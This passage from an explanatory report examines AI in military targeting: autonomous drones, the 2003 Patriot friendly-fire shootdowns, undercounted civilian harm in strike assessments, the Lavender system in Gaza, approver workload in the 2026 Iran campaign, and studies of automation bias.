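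Software can also suggest the target. One Ukrainian interceptor drone detects incoming Russian attack drones before its operator does and marks them with a rectangle, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance*. The operator clicks on the rectangle, and the interceptor carries out the rest of the attack. A person still chooses the target, but that may just mean accepting the software's suggestion.

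In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry described a method for longer-range strikes in which operators fly the drone to a designated target grid, where onboard computers take over navigation and targeting. How much the human decides depends on what the operator specified beforehand. If the operator specified a particular fuel tank, the drone is homing on a chosen target, but if the operator specified any air-defence radar in the grid, the last human act comes before anyone has seen the radar that the drone will hit.

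Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, home on the signals of enemy radars. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which US policy shares, covers these missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. The last human act with a landmine is laying it, which may happen years before it explodes. Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad to be useful in debate.

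### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects by flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to take part in each step, so crews use automatic mode against them.

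In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it descended, its flight path fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

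The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system. It also had only a relayed link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had really been a missile.

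Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White instead of a ballistic missile.

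Both launches followed a human decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, relying on the computer's wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, the last human decision was an order, but the person who gave it did not intend it as permission to fire. The commanders' second check worked only if everyone knew which mode the batteries were in.

The official findings on the F/A-18 were more critical of the operators. US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but that the public summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for failing to abort the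 interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that recommendation unwarranted and based on hindsight. Outsiders cannot fully judge who is right without details of the violations.

Other reviews put more weight on design and training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that earlier tests had shown the system could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training, which emphasised routine drills, did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley concludes that the crews largely did what the Army had taught them.

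Trusting the software was riskier than it seemed because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns amount to one in roughly 20,000 flights. Yet they made up two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. The Defense Science Board noted that a largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks, but this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

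After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that waiting for authorisation would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, but no more ballistic missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short, and warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

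Friendly fire also happens when people have more direct control. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Navy's investigation, released in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributed this to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" from crew members, who should have challenged the mistake. In March 2026, three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait, and people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine they suspected that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

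## Assess: finding out what the strike did

In the assess function, a force estimates what an attack did and how well the weapons worked, and considers whether to attack again. The staff uses these findings in its next decisions, so an error can lead to more bad strikes. Aircraft can usually film a destroyed building, but their cameras cannot show who was inside it. When two journalists visited bombed sites in Iraq, they found that about one airstrike in five had killed a civilian, while the official figures implied one in 157.

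### The parts of combat assessment

The U.S. Army calls this work combat assessment and divides it into three parts:

- *Battle damage assessment* estimates the effect on the target. Intelligence officers are mainly responsible for it.
- *Munitions effectiveness assessment* compares the weapons' performance with what the staff expected. The operations officer leads it, and it may result in a change of munition, tactics or ammunition supply.
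- The *reattack recommendation* is advice to the commander on whether to strike again. The intelligence, fires and operations officers prepare it together.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) adds to these three a separate estimate of civilian harm, called collateral damage assessment. Intelligence staff usually make it from imagery and other sources.

Battle damage assessment has three levels. Physical damage is what blast, fragments and fire did to the target, judged from what observers can see. Functional damage is how much of its ability to do its job the target has lost, and how long the enemy would need to repair or replace it. Analysts infer this from all available intelligence. Target system assessment covers the effect on a whole system, such as the enemy's air defences. The Marine Corps gives that task to the staff of a joint task force or combatant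 command, so a division may have to wait for the answer.

The levels of assessment can give different results, as the river-crossing example shows. The duty officer ordered the guns to fire at four rocket launchers, and the attack guidance was to disable at least three. The findings below are invented.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | What did the shells break? | Drone video | Two launchers burned; the other two look intact |
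| Functional damage | Can the battery still fire? | Intercepted radio calls | No. Fragments cut the hydraulic lines on both surviving launchers, and repairs will take four days |
| Target system | Can enemy rockets still hit the crossing? | Several sources, combined by a higher headquarters | Yes. A second battery will arrive before the division crosses |

Going by the video, the attack fell short and the guns should fire again. The radio calls suggest that the attack did better than planned, because all four launchers are out of action until the division is across. But the commander wanted a safe crossing, and the second battery threatens it as much as the first did. The staff should probably leave the damaged launchers alone for now, keep rocket launchers on the high-payoff target list and send the drone to look for the second battery.

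The munitions assessment depends on the same evidence. Suppose the staff had predicted a 75% chance of disabling three launchers. An analyst who saw only the video would record a failure and might recommend more shells next time, although the shells had worked. Even a real failure would be weak evidence of a bad estimate, since a strike with a 75% chance of success fails one time in four. Three failures in a row would be better evidence, because they would happen less than 2% of the time if the estimates were right.

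### Why units neglect assessment

Assessing strikes and searching for new targets require the same few sensors. In the example, the drone has to stay until the smoke clears, and the radio operators have to keep listening to a battery that the guns have already hit. Meanwhile, neither is available to search for the enemy's air defences, which rank first on the list.

The Army acknowledges that assessment is difficult and slow, and wants staffs to reserve people and sensors for it during planning. But it also lets a unit skip battle damage assessment on a high-payoff target if the unit accepts the risk of not knowing the effect of its fire or the condition of the target. Skipping assessment may be sensible when sensors are scarce and a mistake would matter little. It is also tempting when a mistake would matter a lot, because a staff immediately notices when it lacks a drone for a search but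 may never learn that an earlier strike failed.

The Army describes skipping assessment as a risk to the operation. Its list of possible consequences includes missed objectives and an enemy that keeps critical capabilities, but not civilian harm. A unit that skips assessment may also never learn that it hit the wrong people.

### How errors reach the next decision

The Army expects staffs to update the products of the decide function after each assessment. The Marine Corps lists the products that may change, including the high-payoff target list, the target selection standards, the attack guidance and the battlefield analysis that informs them.

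If an analyst wrongly reports all four launchers destroyed, the staff may take rocket launchers off the list and reassign the drone. If the analyst misses damage, the guns may fire again at wrecks, the kind of unnecessary repeat strike that Gomez complained about in Afghanistan.

Errors about what a target was are harder to catch. In another invented case, an informant reports ten buildings as weapons workshops, but five of them are family homes. Aircraft destroy all ten. If the staff assess only physical damage, they record ten successes, conclude that the informant is reliable, and ask for less confirmation next time. Someone who visited the sites would have found that half the reports were wrong.

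### What software can do, and what cameras miss

Software can take over much of the routine work. It can line up images from before and after a strike, allow for differences in angle and light, and mark what has changed. It can also measure the damaged area, pull the aircrew's report from a database and draft the assessment for an analyst to correct.

One published result on speed comes from a related task, studying civilian surroundings during operations. An AI assistant cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Intercept gives no figure for the assessments' accuracy, which also depends on the information the assistant receives.

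Image comparison is best suited to physical damage. Overhead images don't show what is under a roof or the bodies beneath a collapsed building. A picture of a wrecked workshop doesn't show whether the enemy had moved the machines out before the strike. Even when the dead are visible, it may be impossible to tell from the air whether they were fighters. The Pentagon took weeks to acknowledge that the Kabul strike had killed only civilians.

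### The 2017 study of airstrikes in Iraq

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), published in The New York Times Magazine, is the best-known test of assessment against evidence on the ground in the American-led coalition's air war against Islamic State (ISIS). The journalists visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. For their main sample, they went to all 103 airstrike sites they could identify in three areas that ISIS had held: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of Mosul.

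At the sites they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, and checked satellite images. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived, and confirmed each death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

The Iraqi air force had been bombing the same areas, so Khan and Gopal gave the coalition the coordinates of all 103 sites. Air Force analysts compared them with the coalition's strike log and classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log recorded a strike within 50 metres.

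| Strikes counted | Number of strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites within 50 m of a logged strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
| Sites within 600 m of a logged strike | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| The coalition's own figures for all of Iraq | More than 14,000 | 89 (0.6%) | 466 |

The rate the journalists found on the ground was about 31 times the official rate. In about a third of the deadly strikes, civilians had apparently died because they were near an ISIS target. In about half, the journalists could find no ISIS target nearby, and many of these strikes seemed to be based on poor or outdated intelligence.

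The strictest group had only 30 strikes, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, though even 8% is 12 times the official figure. All three areas sampled were also built-up, while the official rate covers the whole country, including strikes far from any houses. The true national rate may therefore have been below one in five. It could also have been higher, because the sample left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and strikes after December 2016, when a rule change let more commanders call them in.

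The study also provides strong evidence that the coalition's records were incomplete. An Air Force captain who assessed casualty reports said that the military had "100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed". Yet the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water-treatment plant, although the coalition's own video showed a direct hit on the plant. The coalition's most common reason for rejecting reports of civilian deaths was that it had no record of a strike at the reported time and place.

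An assessment can correctly record that a strike destroyed a building but misidentify what the building was. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. That day the coalition posted a video of the strike, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Its internal investigation later found that the houses had been described in intelligence as an ISIS command centre, probably because they were confused with a nearby compound that ISIS had left. Drone footage of the property, 95 minutes in total, showed "no overtly nefarious activity". The coalition took the absence of women and children outdoors as a sign of a headquarters, but most of the filming was in the afternoon heat, and women in the city rarely went out because of the religious police.

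Within six weeks of the strike, an internal review found the report of civilian deaths credible. The coalition still left the four deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". According to Khan and Gopal, the coalition had counted the dead as ISIS.

Officers defended the campaign. A Central Command spokesman called it one of the most precise in military history, and the investigation of the Razzo strike concluded that the targeting process "remains sound". Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's former commander, had written two months before the study appeared that critics relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not match the coalition's detailed assessments. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, conceded to the journalists that the military sees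 "what we see from altitude" and that finding the truth would take both that view and interviews on the ground. The coalition did not routinely send investigators to strike sites, citing access and security. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) reported that the coalition had still not responded publicly three weeks after the study was published.

### Strike results as data for machines

Records like these could also mislead developers of targeting software who use them to check which of a system's past recommendations were right. If a system had recommended every strike in the coalition's records, more than 99% of its recommendations would be logged as killing no civilians. The actual figure would be about 80% if the ground study's rate held everywhere.

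Training a model on the log could do more damage than using the log for scoring. A model trained on the original record of the Razzo strike would treat two family homes as confirmed examples of an enemy facility. It might then recommend striking similar houses, and each one that aircraft destroyed would enter the log as another success.

There is no public evidence that a military has trained or evaluated a targeting system on unverified strike results. But the risk is real, because armed forces keep such records and developers need examples with known answers. One precaution would be to label a strike's result "unknown" until someone has checked it independently. That would leave far fewer usable examples, and they would probably be unrepresentative, because investigators tend to look at strikes that somebody has complained about.

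### American civilian-harm assessment since 2017

In 2022, after press reports of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan placed staff at the combatant commands to assess harm and study the civilian surroundings, according to Just Security. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. The Army began building a shared database for reports of harm, which could have filled some of the gaps found in the 2017 study.

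The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress had been slow, partly because qualified people were hard to hire. The steering committee also took until December 2024, in the plan's final year, to say which office was responsible for each action.

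In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that employees of the Pentagon office for civilian-harm policy soon heard that their office and the centre would close. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army had stopped funding the database, which was due to start work in October 2025. The Intercept reported that the centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

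The Inspector General concluded that the department may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews were under way but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff maintained the department was still meeting its legal duties, but the Inspector General said the Joint Staff had offered no further evidence for its objections.

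The cuts came before the war with Iran. In May 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, had recorded hundreds of incidents by July. Officials told The Intercept that the protection centre's remaining staff could not investigate major cases such as the strike on the school in Minab.

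The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, not counting its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars counted reports of at least 224 civilians killed in that spring's Yemen campaign alone. The gap is narrower than in 2017, when Airwars' highest estimate for Iraq was about six times the official count. But Zahn (2026) pointed out in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that dozens of victims from 2025 remain unaccounted for.

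Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and that criticism of the cuts may lead him to restore part of it. In September 2026 a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had helped to found the group but sent no delegation.

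## How much a human approver can check as the process speeds up

If software proposes more targets and the number of people approving strikes stays the same, either each review gets shorter or targets wait in a queue. One Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza. The Israeli military describes a much more thorough procedure. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in under six weeks. Officials stressed that humans made the final decisions, but the strike counts do not show how long each decision took.

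### Approval as a stage with limited capacity

A hypothetical headquarters has ten approvers who each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 7,200 minutes (10 × 12 × 60). If software and analysts propose *N* targets a day, the approvers have an average of 7,200/*N* minutes to check each one.

| Proposed targets a day | Average review | Approvers needed for 30-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 5 |
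| 1,000 | 7 minutes 12 seconds | 42 |
| 3,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 125 |
| 5,000 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 209 |

The third row reflects a European general's stated wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, reported in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Faster detection raises the number in the first column but does not add to the 7,200 minutes.

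The averages also overstate the time available for each target, because approvers spend part of a shift on briefings and handovers, and targets do not arrive evenly. Suppose the ten work in two shifts of five, and half of a day's 1,000 targets arrive in the two hours after a satellite passes over. The five on duty then have a combined 600 minutes for 500 targets, or 72 seconds per target.

If a commander required 15 minutes of review per target, the ten approvers would get through 480 targets a day. With 1,000 arriving daily, the backlog would grow by 520 a day, and most mobile targets in it would have moved before anyone reviewed them.

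Approvers could also divide their time unequally. If they spend 30 minutes on each of the 100 riskiest targets, they still have 4 minutes 40 seconds for each of the other 900. This works only if the staff can tell which targets are risky. The school in Minab was on a list of "verified" targets, so it might well have received the shorter review.

When approvers shorten their reviews to keep up with more proposals, the number of wrong targets they approve can grow faster than the workload. Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong, and approvers catch 80% of the errors in a seven-minute review but only 30% in a minute and a half. These catch rates are invented, and a military would have to measure its own. With 1,000 proposals a day and seven-minute reviews, approvers would let 20 wrong targets through. With 5,000 a day and the shorter reviews, they would let 350 through, more than seventeen times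 as many for five times the workload.

### Lavender in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the outlet Local Call, is the most detailed public account of hurried approval. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets.

According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It probably used positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers label some people as known members and leave everyone else unlabeled (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Such a data set contains no confirmed civilians, so the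 developers cannot use it to measure directly how often the software flags civilians.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then let officers act on its selections without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

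The officers said that, apart from estimating civilian harm, they only had to check that a suspected junior member was a man before approving a strike. They made this check because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, and they could do it by listening to a voice. The officer who gave the figure of 20 seconds, whom +972 calls B., did dozens of these checks a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

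Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so the ten approvers in the example could finish in less than two days. At half an hour each, they would need 154 days. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. The rate may not have held, because a sample taken at one threshold does not measure the errors at a lower one, and B. said the army lowered the score needed for an attack on days without enough targets. At times this brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

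A longer voice check would not have helped much. B. described a common error in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. The new owner would still pass the check. To catch the mistake, someone had to find out who was now using the phone, and the procedure did not require that.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that intelligence officers should spend their time only on senior commanders. That is a reasonable use of scarce reviewers if a mistake about a junior member does little harm. But two of the officers said the army had permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member it attacked, so a mistake could kill a whole family.

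The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm for each strike rather than by category.

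In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, described software that rates people by their similarity to known militants. He said "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the software was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military has no such predictive tool.

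The evidence about how carefully people made those decisions is weaker. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the claims of unnamed officers, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army had used the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The IDF and the officers could both be partly right, since the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work, and nobody outside the military knows how typical it was.

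### The pace of the Iran campaign

The table shows the running total of American strikes on Iran and the average pace since the campaign began on 28 February 2026.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 625 |
| To 11 March | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| To 6 April | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

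The first figure comes from *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and the second from a military fact sheet quoted in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Admiral Cooper of Central Command gave the third in a video, and the last is from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

If the ten hypothetical approvers had handled this campaign, they would have had about 21 minutes per target on average and seven on the first day. The real figures could be much higher or lower. Approvers also review proposals they reject, which the count of strikes leaves out. But analysts had prepared many of the targets before the war, and Tollast and colleagues write that the campaign relied on decades of accumulated data. Much of the checking for these targets could have been finished long before the first day, if the records were still up to date.

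Approvers had less time to check targets that appeared during the fighting. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic and that forces had "immediately addressed" them, LatestLY reported. That is about 100 a day, and most of the checking had to wait until each target appeared.

According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said that with AI tools, work that took hours or even days now takes seconds, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He repeated in April that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", as quoted in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Both statements would be true even if an approver spent only 20 seconds on a target.

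Critics have focused on that gap. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no measured times. Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Pentagon could answer much of this criticism by publishing the number of approvers, the median review time and the share of proposals they rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because a rate near zero would mean either that the proposals were excellent or that the reviews were catching few mistakes.

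Feldstein also doubts that the pace achieved what leaders expected. He thinks they confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. According to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

In April 2026 ARI, an American advocacy group, asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, arguing that time pressure turns supervision into rubber-stamping. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a weapon has locked on to an ambulance and stop the attack, but it is too short to check intelligence. At five seconds per target, the ten approvers could review 86,400 targets a day.

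### Experiments on automation bias

A longer review helps only if the approver is willing to disagree with the software. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as showing an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave random advice, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

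When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, which is no better than guessing. Whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen made no difference.

The participants were not trained targeting staff and had only a fleeting memory to rely on, so they had some reason to defer to a second opinion. A trained officer can normally ask for another image or call an analyst, so the size of the effect probably doesn't apply to a well-run targeting cell. It may apply better to an officer who has 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence, and is therefore in a similar position to the participants.

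Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

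This sample also came from the general public, but the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The study did not test that directly. It compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and may have differed in other ways too.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a flight simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998) and found that they too missed problems the automation failed to report and followed incorrect automated cues. Telling pilots they would be held accountable did not significantly improve their performance. Pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also trained soldiers, and their training had taught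 them to trust the system.

The type of software matters too. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, list automation bias among the common objections to decision-support systems, but warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. In the first two experiments, people chose between two labels. An officer who compares five weapons for a target has to think about how they differ, and may be less likely to accept the first suggestion. Neither experiment shows what happens after a person has approved hundreds of correct recommendations in a row, which is probably the most important difference from real work.

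Armed forces could measure this in exercises by adding deliberately wrong targets to the approvers' queue and counting how many are approved. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. In real operations, armed forces could investigate strikes afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

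### The case for speeding up

Software can give an approver more time to think. In the example with 1,000 targets a day, the approver has 7 minutes 12 seconds for each target. If finding images, maps and the no-strike list takes six minutes, 72 seconds remain for judgment. Software that cuts the search to 30 seconds leaves 6 minutes 42 seconds, more than five times as long.

The gain disappears if the headquarters uses the software to process more than about 4,200 targets a day. At 5,000 a day, the same approver has 56 seconds for judgment after the search, less than before the headquarters had the software. Whether automation improves review therefore depends on how commanders use the time it saves, and a goal such as 3,000 targets a day commits much of that time in advance.

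Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher kills two people an hour on average. Ten more minutes of checking would lower the chance that the vehicle is a civilian lorry from 10% to 5%, and attacking the lorry would kill five civilians. On average, the delay causes about 0.33 deaths and the check prevents 0.25. These figures are close, and attacking the wrong vehicle would also leave the launcher free to keep firing, which strengthens the case for checking. The law of war also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so a commander cannot decide by this calculation alone.

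Delaying a strike has almost no downside when the target is a building that isn't harming anyone that day. Urgency is therefore a strong argument for acting quickly against launchers and artillery, but a weak one for most fixed sites. In the Iran campaign, up to two-thirds of the targets were not dynamic. An attacker may need to strike many of them at once to achieve surprise, but that is a reason to check them before the war.

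*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) makes the strongest military case for automation. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who now advises the technology company Oracle, and his plan relies heavily on cloud computing, which Oracle sells. In Libya in 2011, he writes, NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day against a weak opponent because it was short of aircraft, it had few accredited targeting specialists, its systems handled data too slowly, and its members' laws and policies differed. A war against a major power would involve hundreds of targets a day.

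Hart wants to increase capacity more than tenfold without adding staff. He would keep tight human control over strikes on sensitive strategic targets, but would let the system choose a weapon and direct the attack against artillery and missile launchers, with no direct human involvement if necessary, because he thinks these targets need a faster response than people can give. Without a human approver, the time needed for checking would no longer limit the pace of these strikes, but the accuracy of the software would become decisive. Hart accepts that the technology would need thorough assurance but does not say what error rate would be acceptable.

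### Where the delays arise

The approver's own check may be only a small part of the delay. Tollast and colleagues examined how targeting would work if British forces fought a much larger Russian army, and found that much of the friction is organisational.

Senior officers and ministers got used to close involvement in individual strikes during the campaigns against terrorist groups, when staffs could spend weeks planning an operation. They could not be as closely involved in hundreds of strikes a day, especially if the enemy was disrupting communications. British procedures already allow them to delegate, so Tollast and colleagues think habit and culture are more of an obstacle than process. Social media may strengthen the habit. One defence ministry official told them that pictures of damage appear at once and prompt demands for ministers to account for it, which gives ministers a reason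 to keep control.

Sensors are another constraint. Equipment that detects radio and radar signals can find hundreds of possible targets quickly, but the enemy can transmit false signals, and direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range. Unless the area is remote and empty, the staff usually needs a second sensor to confirm what is there. The same few drones and satellites have to cover many targets, so detecting more targets can lengthen the wait for confirmation.

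Staffs also have to consult each other, for example when air and land headquarters want the same scarce missiles. Tollast and colleagues warn that without this consultation, fast and decentralised strikes could wear an enemy down without defeating it.

The source of the delay matters. Suppose a strike takes 40 minutes from first detection to the order to fire.

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detecting the target | 2 |
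| Waiting for a second sensor | 15 |
| Consulting other headquarters | 5 |
| Waiting for someone with authority | 15 |
| The approver's check | 3 |

Instant detection would save two minutes, and abolishing the check would save three. Giving authority to an officer already in the room would save up to 15. With that change, a force could double the length of the check and still act up to 12 minutes sooner.

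Tollast and colleagues do not measure any delays. Their evidence comes from documents and interviews with officials, service members and people in industry. They identify plausible causes of delay but cannot rank them. Four technology and defence companies helped fund the project.

Tollast and colleagues also argue that safeguards add time, since a legal review is an additional step even when software does part of it. They disagree with the team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, which has adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Some of the practitioners they interviewed would prefer fewer safeguards, arguing that Britain's likely enemies do not observe them.

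Delegation would ease the limit on approval by shortening the wait for a decision and increasing the number of people who can make one. It also moves decisions to junior commanders, and Tollast and colleagues expect some of those decisions to cause serious civilian harm or escalation, for which ministers would have to answer. A force that wants more approvers also has to prepare them in advance, since NATO's targeting specialists need formal training and accreditation.

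## What official rules require humans to decide

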